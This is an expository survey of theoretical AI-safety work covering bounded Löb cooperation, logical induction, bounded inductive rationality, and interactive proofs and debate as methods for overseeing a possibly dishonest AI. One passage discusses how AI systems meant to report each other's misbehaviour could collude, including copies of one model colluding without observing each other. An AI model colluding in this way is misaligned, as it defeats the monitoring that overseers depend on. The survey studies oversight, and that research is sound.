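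Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general solid with flat faces, or if the equations become slightly more complex. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

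These hardness results assume only that NP has no fast algorithms, so the refutations of October 2026 don't affect them. But they concern the hardest instances, and typical ones may be easier. The simplex is a more serious limitation, because many natural problems have outcomes that are lists of probabilities adding up to 1, and such lists form a simplex.

### Pitt's delaying trick

In a footnote, Kosoy and Pathak point out that polynomial time would be an empty requirement if learners only had to succeed eventually. Suppose a learner needs 2^m steps to process m observations. With a delaying trick named after the computer scientist Leonard Pitt, after T rounds it has processed only the first log₂T observations, which takes about T steps. The learner now runs in polynomial time and still learns eventually.

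But the delayed learner learns extremely slowly. After a million rounds it has processed 20 observations. If the original learner's average loss per round after m observations is 1/√m, the delayed learner still loses about 0.22 per round, and its total regret is about 220,000. To get the loss down to 0.01, it must process 10,000 observations, which takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Its average loss still tends to zero, because its regret after T rounds, about T/√(log₂T), grows more slowly than T.

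Kosoy and Pathak therefore also limit how fast regret can grow with T. It must be at most T^(1−α), for some fixed α > 0, multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The delayed learner fails because T/√(log₂T) eventually exceeds every such bound. The factor must be polynomial because a learner could otherwise wait until T is exponentially large in the description's length and then solve the problem by brute force.

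A limit on computing time that rules out a great deal in one setting may rule out nothing in another. A cipher has to resist an attacker on a message of a given length, whereas a learner keeps receiving data and may use more time as the data accumulates. Bounded optimality doesn't have this loophole, because a letter-sorting machine, for example, loses points for every letter that goes past while it computes.

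### Cooperation between programs that search for short proofs

Two copies of FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem. But FairBot may search forever if no proof exists. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studied a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. Two copies of FairBotₖ also cooperate if k is large enough, although one would expect each to search for a proof about the other until it reaches its limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about this case, and none gave a correct argument at first.

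The proof uses a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows sufficiently faster than log k. Suppose a formal system can prove, for all k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Here p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, and f(k) is k.

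The proof fits within the limit because one general argument covers every k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing k down, which takes about log₂k symbols. For k = 1,000,000, that adds 20 symbols, while the limit is a million.

In 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking an open problem for Levine. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem with the proof checker Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

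They also settled what happens when FairBotₖ meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBotₖ into CupodBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects, so FairBotₖ must defect and CupodBot must cooperate.

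Nobody has worked out how large k has to be. Critch's theorem shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and Levine asks for a bound on how much longer the proof of the conclusion is than the proof of Löb's condition. Another open question is whether FairBotₖ cooperates with a program, considered by Duclaux and colleagues, that cooperates with everyone unless it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot. The program finds no such proof against FairBotₖ, so it cooperates. FairBotₖ will cooperate in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails. If it could, the proof system would be able to prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction shorter than about n symbols, and logicians don't know whether such short proofs exist.

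A limit on the length of proofs is much weaker than a limit on time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols to search. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical, and work out what the programs do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. The programs are bounded in that they always stop, but they would take too long to use in a negotiation.

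### Trained neural networks

The AI systems people actually build are neural networks, which don't average over all programs, consult oracles or search for formal proofs. A sceptic might therefore ask why AIXI should be a better model of future AI than a chess program or a national economy. Defenders of AIXI answer that it is the simplest model in which many of the problems appear, and that researchers can relax its assumptions later, as they have with reflective oracles.

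Meulemans and colleagues claim a closer connection to today's systems. A large language model trained to predict text also predicts its own outputs, so they consider their self-predicting agents an "appealing theoretical model organism" for such models. But they point out that developers usually start with the predictive model and then train it by rewarding what worked in the past, which is not how their agents choose. Their theorems also require a grain of truth, and nobody has shown that a trained network has one.

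Lewandowski and colleagues defined a measure of how well an agent keeps learning new and increasingly complex behaviour, and proved that an agent's capacity limits its score. In their experiments, larger deep linear networks scored higher, but ordinary deep networks, which are nonlinear, struggled to keep learning at all. The capacity limit applies to every network, but it didn't predict this difference.

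The negative results are generally easier to apply to neural networks than the positive ones. A neural network is an algorithm, so if no fast algorithm can learn some class of problems, no network that trains quickly can either. The ellipsoid learner's regret bound, by contrast, applies only to that learner and doesn't guarantee anything about a network trained on the same problem.

In most real cases, AI systems know something about each other but can't read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for programs of any kind, that if each player can change what it does without changing what the other observes, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both defect. In their simulations with a small set of programs, cooperation mostly increased as the programs learned more about each other. When one AI system is supposed to report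 another's misbehaviour, cooperation between them is collusion, so a designer might prevent it by limiting what they can observe about each other.

That theorem assumes that the players choose their programs independently, which two copies of the same language model don't do. If the copies reason like the twins described by Meulemans and colleagues, they could collude without observing anything about each other.

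## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Suppose you know which program a computer is running but not what it will output. You may be unsure because you can't see the input, or because you know the input but haven't worked through the program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to separate two kinds of doubt. Standard probability theory handles doubt about the input but not doubt about the calculation. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. By the same reasoning, every theorem must have probability 1, including the ones nobody has proved.

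Mathematicians do have doubts of this kind, and evidence changes them. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, many people became more confident that infinitely many pairs differ by 2, but they couldn't use probability theory to work out how much more confident to be. Hacking's looser rule for betting prices allows such doubts but doesn't determine how strong they should be.

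Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 conditions that people had proposed for good reasoning about unproved statements. Some of these conflict. For example, no computable method can both become fully consistent in the limit and grow certain of every true generalisation as it sees more instances. The researchers designed their method to meet only two conditions, that an algorithm can carry it out and that no efficient bettor can exploit it. They then proved that ten of the others follow from these two.

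### Prices and traders

No real reasoner is safe from de Finetti's bookmaker, so Garrabrant and colleagues kept the bets and limited the bookmaker's computing time. Their set-up has four parts:

- **Prices.** On day n, the reasoner gives each statement φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth £1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and anyone can buy or sell shares at the listed price.
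- **A deductive process.** A slow program publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n it might have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that produces orders for each day, which can depend on all the prices so far. It has to produce the day's orders in time polynomial in n, and the orders have to change continuously with the prices.
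- **Exploitation.** A "plausible world" on day n labels every statement true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed loss but has no upper limit.

A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no such trader exploits.

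Suppose a reasoner always prices φ at 0.5 and "not φ" at 0.3. A trader can buy one share of each every day for 80p. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the pair is worth £1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 20p a day without risking a loss. This works whatever φ means, even if the deductive process never settles it. If the reasoner corrected the prices after 100 days, the trader's gains would stop at £20, which would not count as exploitation. A reasoner can therefore make any finite number of mistakes and still meet the criterion.

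A more careful trader would buy only when the total is below £1. Its orders have to be continuous, so it can't jump from buying a whole share of each to buying none, but it can buy in proportion to the shortfall. When the two prices add up to 80p, it buys a fifth of a share of each and gains 4p. The shortfall has to shrink towards zero, or these gains would add up without limit.

Continuity is necessary because a statement can refer to its own price. Take the statement "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the statement is true and traders should buy. If the price is 0.5 or more, it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would stop them from profiting. A trader with continuous orders has to pass through a price at which it does neither. (Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering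 at random in the borderline case.)

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by writing an algorithm that produces one. On day n it does the following:

1. It lists the traders. The algorithm pairs every program with every polynomial, and cancels a program's orders if it runs for longer than its polynomial allows. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list, and the algorithm uses the first n entries.
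2. It limits their budgets. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than £b in any plausible world. A trader that exploits the prices has some limit on its losses, so a copy with a large enough b trades exactly as the original does.
3. It combines the copies into one firm. The copy of trader k with budget b gets the weight 2^−(k+b). The firm can then lose at most the sum of all the b × 2^−(k+b), which is £2. If any copy could gain without limit, so could the firm, because the firm owns a fixed fraction of that copy and can't lose more than £2 on the rest.
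4. It looks for prices at which the firm gains at most £2^−n that day, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Over all days the firm gains less than £1, so it doesn't exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that prices of this kind always exist. Under the theorem, any continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. Here each point of the cube is a list of prices for the statements the firm trades in. The map raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices and lowers it by the number the firm would sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. At a point that the map doesn't move, the firm can only be buying shares that already cost £1 and selling shares that already cost nothing. Neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm can't usually find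 this point exactly, so it tries lists of fractions one after another until one is close enough.

When there is only one statement, the price is a compromise between the traders. Suppose that at price p one trader buys 3(0.7 − p) shares and another buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 2.4 − 4p shares, which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. The price is closer to 0.7 than to 0.3 because the first trader places larger orders. Traders that have done well can afford larger orders, and those that have used up their budgets drop out.

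AIXI also combines many programs, but each of its hypotheses has to predict everything the agent will observe. A trader can contribute one small piece of knowledge, such as that the prices of φ and "not φ" should add up to £1, and leave everything else to other traders.

### What follows from the criterion

Nearly all theorems about logical inductors have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit that flaw to make unlimited gains.

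For example, the price of each statement settles down. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever. A trader could buy one share each time the price was below 40p and sell it each time the price was above 60p. It would never hold more than one share, so it could never lose more than 40p, and it would gain over 20p per cycle. The same argument works for any other two levels, so the price has to converge. (The full proof smooths out the orders to make them continuous.)

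The limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem tends to 1, and the price of every statement that the theorems refute tends to 0. If the theorems neither prove nor refute φ, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0 because a trader could then buy one share when the price fell below 50p, another below 25p, another below 12.5p, and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares for less than £1 in total. Since φ remains possible, there would always be a plausible world in which every share paid out.

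Here the method also does not meet the condition about generalisations. For any particular search for a contradiction in arithmetic, a logical inductor eventually assigns a high probability to the search failing. But it never assigns probability 1 to arithmetic containing no contradiction at all, because arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Consistency in the limit is easy to achieve on its own, by pricing everything at 0 and raising a price to 1 when a proof appears. A logical inductor can also anticipate proofs. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. Then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs get longer and longer. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general, and let φₙ be the statement that it does so on input n. Even if the deductive process needs 2ⁿ days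 to confirm φₙ, the price of φₙ will be close to 1 on day n once n is large enough. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

Prices are also calibrated, in the sense that about 80% of the statements priced near 0.8 turn out to be true, provided that this proportion converges. It may not converge in a series that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. One remote digit of π determines whether the next ten statements are true, another determines the next hundred, and another the next thousand. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each statement at 0.5, but will often look badly calibrated because the latest block outnumbers everything before it.

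Suppose the nth statement says that some extremely remote digit of π is a 7. If no efficient method, even one that uses the prices, can pick out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to 0.1. This condition is Church's test for a random sequence with a limit on computing time. If the price stayed at 0.05, a trader that kept buying would gain 5p a share on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition, so the result for π is conditional. The price of 0.1 is also safe only against traders with limited computing time, because a trader that could calculate the digits would buy only the winning shares, at 10p each.

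A logical inductor's price for φ today is also close to its expected value for φ's price on a later day. Its probability for φ, conditional on φ's later price being above 0.95, is at least about 0.95. Mathematicians and philosophers had found this kind of self-trust difficult to formalise because statements about one's own beliefs easily lead to paradox. For the statement "the price of this statement on day n is below 0.8", a logical inductor's price tends to 0.8, and gets so close that efficient traders can't determine which side of 0.8 it is on.

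### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and called their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They gave no figure, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. But even if the firm trades in only ten statements on some day, trying every combination of prices in whole pence would mean testing about 10²⁰ combinations, each against up to 1,024 ways of labelling the statements true or false. Later days bring more statements and require finer prices.

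A designer could reduce the computation required by allowing only simpler traders, such as those that take at most n² steps. The researchers chose polynomial time for mathematical convenience and say the framework would work with other limits. Simpler traders would detect fewer patterns, so the prices would be worse.

The lack of a useful convergence rate is harder to avoid. No algorithm can tell you, for every theorem and every small margin, a day after which the theorem's price will stay within that margin of 1. If one could, you could use it to decide whether any statement is a theorem. You would search for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was ever outside a margin after the day given for that margin. If the statement is a theorem, you eventually find the proof. If it isn't, its price tends to something below 1, so it eventually fails the check for some margin. This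 would settle every statement of arithmetic, which Turing's result about halting implies no algorithm can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor remains one if you change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting them all to zero. So no finite record of a system's prices can show whether the system satisfies the criterion. Pitt's delaying trick relied on the same weakness in standards that concern only the long run.

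*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a bounded reasoner can do, and no effective estimates of how much computation it needs for a task. Upper bounds would be valuable for safety, because people supervising an AI system would like to know which flaws in their methods it can't find. All the theorems about logical inductors instead describe what they eventually learn. A shorter version of the work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls logical induction a "partial solution". That seems fair, because logical induction shows that an algorithm can hold reasonable degrees of belief about unproved statements, but gives little help to someone who wants to know today how likely a particular conjecture is.

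### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor doesn't select which problems to work on, and users can't direct it to focus on one conjecture. It also has no method for evaluating whether another hour of calculation would be worthwhile, and it doesn't select actions.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, explain why an agent can't just look up the likely results of each action in the prices and take the best action. The prices can stay wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. Suppose they wrongly imply that crossing a certain bridge would be a disaster. The agent never crosses, so no trader ever loses money on the mistake, and it can last forever. The agent could avoid this by sometimes acting at random, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think a theory of rationality should require that.

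They proposed a theory that replaces probabilities with promises. In each round, the agent chooses one of several options, states an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
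- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. In these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0, and a known payment x that varies from round to round. The hypothesis "take x and expect x" always earns the expected amount, so the agent can't go on rejecting it, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.49" earns about 0.5 per test if the digits are unpredictable. After 1,000 tests it has earned about 10 more than expected, so the agent can't go on rejecting it either. The same is true with any number between 0.49 and 0.5 in place of 0.49. The agent's estimates therefore rise to at least the larger of x and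 0.5, and by the first condition it has to earn that much on average. To do so, it must take the digit when x is below 0.5 and take x when x is above 0.5, in nearly every round. The hypothesis "take the digit and expect 0.8" would earn about 300 less than expected in 1,000 tests, so the agent could reject it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward. In round n, the ith hypothesis on the list also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²). Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has lost everything can bid again. But the allowances for the whole list add up to only about 24 over the first million rounds, which limits the agent's overestimation of its rewards to an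 average of at most about 0.000024 per round.

The theory also covers choices that are a problem for an agent that knows every logical truth. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that could work out its own choice and always took the better option would contradict itself, because the option it didn't choose would always be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take A almost every time because it finds that B pays nothing whenever it takes B, and it never has to decide what B would have paid when it takes A.

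Because these agents judge an option by the rewards they got when they took it, they usually act as evidential decision theory recommends. Two of them can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each considers only the current round. However, the theorem allows any pattern of play in which each player does better than it could guarantee alone. They might cooperate in every round or in only one out of a hundred, so the theory doesn't predict cooperation.

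Like logical induction, the theory only describes behaviour in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could determine what odds to offer on a particular conjecture. They also prove that the agent generally has to be slower than its hypotheses. An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time can't itself run within that time.

### Countermarkets, forecasters and AI systems

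Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, explains why no trading program can profit in every market. For any trading program that always returns an exact position, another program can run it and move the price against that position, just as some program can defeat any computable method of predicting Bob's moves. Suppose the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each time, and the trading program buys one share and then bets on a fall with one share. The price drops to 90 and then rises to 99, so the program loses 10 and then 9. Svozil presents this as an exposition of known ideas, and the argument doesn't depend on logical induction.

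Svozil's market defeats only the program it was built for, since someone who made the opposite bets would profit. A logical inductor trades against every efficient trader at once and can't make them all lose, so the logical induction criterion requires only that none of them gain without limit. Svozil also shows that a trader who has the program that generates a constantly moving price, and enough time to run it, can profit at every step. In logical induction, the limit on traders' computing time prevents them from doing something similar.

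In AI safety, Levine suggests using logical induction when one program interacts with another that is unfamiliar to it. Unlike FairBot, an agent with a logical inductor could assign a probability to the statement that its opponent will cooperate, and update that probability while searching for a proof.

So far, logical induction does not appear to have changed how anyone trains or checks an AI system. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical experiment, in which engineers would choose a narrow subject and a small collection of very fast traders, then use standard methods such as gradient descent to find approximate prices. They left open whether this would work. Oesterheld and colleagues also ended by asking whether their theory could help people build better systems.

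The closest current practice is testing whether language models' forecasts are consistent, as Paleka and colleagues do. Suppose a model assigns a law a 45% chance of passing by June and a 40% chance of passing by December. A tester can sell a ticket that pays £1 if the law passes by June for 45p, and buy the equivalent December ticket for 40p. If the law passes by June, both tickets pay, and if it hasn't passed by December, neither does. The tester keeps 5p in both cases. If it passes between June and December, only the December ticket pays, and the tester gains £1.05. The tester finds the error without knowing anything about the law or waiting for the result, so such tests are useful for questions that nobody can answer yet.

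These tests resemble the trader that buys both φ and "not φ", but they need only de Finetti's theorem, because they look for a sure loss in a few answers given at one time. A test closer to logical induction would record a model's probabilities for a long series of mathematical statements and let simple trading programs search for patterns in its errors. The statements could be about the outputs of slow programs, which the testers could run later to settle the bets.

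## Human judgment as an oracle in proofs about AI oversight

Consistency tests catch an AI system that contradicts itself, but a consistent system can still be wrong. Complexity theorists have studied a stronger form of questioning called an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier will very probably reject a false one, whatever the prover does. In alignment, the prover would be an AI system and the verifier a person, but the most powerful interactive proofs require the verifier to do something no person can do.

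### Checking a prover nobody trusts

Suppose you are colour-blind, and a friend claims that two balls that look identical to you have different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. If the colours differ, your friend can always tell. If they don't, your friend has to guess, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So after 20 correct answers, you can be confident that the colours differ, even though you can't see the difference yourself.

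The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, shows how much a verifier can check through such questioning. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, because an algorithm can try every possible solution one at a time, reusing the same memory. It also contains the problem of playing Go perfectly, if the rules limit the number of moves.

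The main step in the proof turns logic into polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. These expressions agree with logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as x = 37, where the logical statement has no meaning.

As a small example, suppose the prover has to show how many of the four combinations of x and y make "x or y" true. The right answer is 3. Both sides do arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

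1. The prover states the total and sends a polynomial h(x), which should be the sum of x + y − xy over y = 0 and y = 1. An honest prover sends h(x) = x + 1.
2. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) equals the stated total. Here 1 + 2 = 3.
3. The verifier picks a random r between 0 and 100, works out the sum at x = r, and compares it with h(r).

A prover who claims that the total is 4 has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1, to pass the second step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 values of r will fail to expose the false claim. With more variables, the verifier can't work out the sum at x = r without help, so the prover has to justify h(r) in the same way, one variable at a time. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the verifier needs only about 100 rounds. Shamir extended the method from counting to every problem in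 PSPACE.

### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses two competing provers instead of one. It models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm H and assumes the AI systems have unlimited computing power. Without help, H can settle the problems in P. If an AI system can show it a solution to check, H can settle those in NP. If a second system can then reply with an objection, H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that, for all y, H accepts x and y?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle every problem in PSPACE.

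The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to rewrite any problem in PSPACE as a statement of this alternating form. Suppose the statement is "there is an x such that, for all y, x or y is true". Alice argues that it is true and picks x, and Bob argues that it is false and picks y. Alice wins by picking x = 1, whatever Bob does. If "x or y is true" is replaced with "x equals y", Bob wins by picking the value Alice didn't. In both games the player arguing for the truth has a winning strategy, and the judge only evaluates the formula for one pair of values. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can find the winner by searching the possible games one at a time.

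Irving and colleagues also show how two debaters could count prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6. She has to split the total, and says 4 are below 8 and 3 are between 8 and 15. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims 1 prime from 8 to 11 and 2 from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the 2. Alice claims there is one prime in the pair 12 and 13 and another in the pair 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, Alice has to name 14 or 15, and the judge checks that number. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, this takes about 100 rounds, whereas the fastest counting method the paper cites takes about 2⁵⁰ steps.

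Irving and colleagues described these results as analogies, since they didn't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem assumes perfect play. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the same point about a family of oversight methods. If a method reaches a complexity class, its answers to problems in that class are right when the model plays optimally, but a person may not be able to confirm them. In practice, debate also depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

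"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only six pixels of each image, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Two debaters then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images when the dishonest debater had to commit to one wrong digit at the start, and on 74.4% without that rule.

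### Why the proof has to relativise

One prover is enough to reach PSPACE, but a second is useful when the formula includes a question for a person, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. In the third step of the one-prover method, the verifier has to evaluate the formula at a value such as x = 37. A person can judge a clause that someone has written, but if x is one of the bits that encode the clause, no clause corresponds to x = 37, so the person has nothing to judge. With a complete circuit diagram of the person, the person could be translated into a polynomial too, but nobody has such a diagram.

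Theorists therefore model human judgment as an oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Most of the work is mechanical, but the system must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and each decision about whether a study has such a flaw is a question for the oracle.

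In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle, whose yes-or-no answers are set in advance by coin tosses. With such an oracle, interaction with one prover can no longer solve every problem that can be solved with polynomial memory. Debate still can, because Alice and Bob choose only ordinary values and the judge consults the oracle when evaluating the formula at the end. Unlike Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE, the proof that debate reaches PSPACE relativises, meaning that it still holds when an oracle is added.

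In June 2025 Irving used this difference to propose the heuristic that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The table shows how this heuristic changes what a theorist needs to reach three classes of problems. NEXP is like NP, except that a solution can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. RE is the much larger class in MIP∗ = RE, the theorem that first refuted Connes's conjecture.

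| Class | What is enough without an oracle | What is enough with one |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who may collude but can't communicate | Two competing provers who can cross-examine each other |
| RE | Two provers who may collude and share entangled particles (MIP∗ = RE) | Two competing provers who can point to entries in a table of unlimited size |

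In cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020, one debater can put a series of questions to the other, who answers each without remembering the earlier answers. A liar then can't adjust its story along the way. (Irving calls the last row silly, because no computer has unlimited memory.)

The heuristic excludes methods that people had good reason to take seriously, since the theorems in the middle column are all true. It rests on the fact that people can answer questions but can't be rewritten as polynomials, which holds whether or not one prefers debate. Irving presents it only as a heuristic, without exactly defining a non-relativising result, and limits it to cases where something like a person does the checking. A program that checks formal proofs has no hidden workings, so other methods may suit it. The heuristic is only a necessary condition, because an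 oracle for human judgment doesn't represent the debaters' limits. An obfuscated argument may have a flaw that neither debater can find.

Satisfying the heuristic with two competing provers weakens the safety guarantee. In the middle column, the verifier is safe however the provers behave, but in the right-hand column it is safe only if at least one prover is arguing for the truth and is good enough to win.

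### Doing without the second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to that price. Debate requires two AI systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth, and they think this may not be realistic. They accept that a useful proof has to relativise, but they dispute that it needs a second prover. (UK AISI's Alignment Project, which also supports work on debate, helped to fund them.)

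*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method with a single prover can let the verifier ask a random oracle only a few questions in every case. (ROM stands for "random oracle model".) Some computations of t steps require on the order of t questions, whatever help the prover gives. This holds even if the method only has to resist cheats with limited computing power.

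Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if all of them are fair. A dishonest prover claims that a human expert would approve every clause, when the expert would actually reject one. A verifier who asks the expert about ten random clauses has a 1% chance of finding the unfair one. In a debate, the opposing debater can point to that clause, so the verifier has to ask the expert only about it.

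Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by adding conditions. The first is that the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same if someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers.

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, including the questions for people, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the full list of questions and answers. From then on, the prover can't change the list without breaking the cryptography.
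2. The prover shows, using an existing method for computations without an oracle, that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the list at random, asks a person the questions at those places, and compares the answers with the prover's.

Suppose the caffeine review covers 400 studies, and its conclusion would stay the same if any 20 of the decisions about flaws were changed. Then ε is 0.05 and the verifier asks a person 40 questions. If the prover has misreported 20 answers or fewer, the conclusion is still right. If it has misreported more, the chance that 40 random checks miss all of them is at most about 13%, or about 0.2% with 120 checks. A review of 40,000 studies would also need only 40 questions if its conclusion could tolerate changes to the same share of decisions, 5%. This version assumes that a cheating prover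 has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also have versions that are secure against a prover with unlimited power, but the number of questions then grows if later questions depend on earlier answers.

The second condition is that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. The verifier then needs to ask it only one question, because two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly reveal a false answer. But the verifier must question the oracle at values other than 0 and 1, such as 37, so this method doesn't apply to a person. Chen and colleagues suggest that it better fits databases such as the web, since any table of 0s and 1s can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. This method doesn't require the computation to be robust.

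The case for using the first method with people therefore depends on how many human tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that these tasks ought to be robust, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers isn't worth much. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy doesn't make the method efficient for the contract. If 11 people judge each of the 1,000 clauses, the prover can hide a bad clause by misreporting 6 of the 11,000 answers. The computation tolerates only 5 wrong answers, or one in 2,200, so the verifier has to ask 4,400 questions, compared with 1,000 if one person is asked about every clause. Even with more people, the number of questions stays above 4,000. The method saves effort when a conclusion depends on the general pattern of many judgments, but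 safety questions often resemble the contract, where one hidden flaw is enough to cause harm.

The method also requires the verifier to know the steps of the computation, even if it lacks the time to carry them out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI system on a task that nobody knows how to do, and whether realistic oversight tasks are robust at all.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

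In the contract example, Bob knows where to look, which also saves the judge most of the reading. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the debate together, to decide correctly. The paper proves that for every problem debate can solve efficiently, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough, where n is the length of the input in bits.

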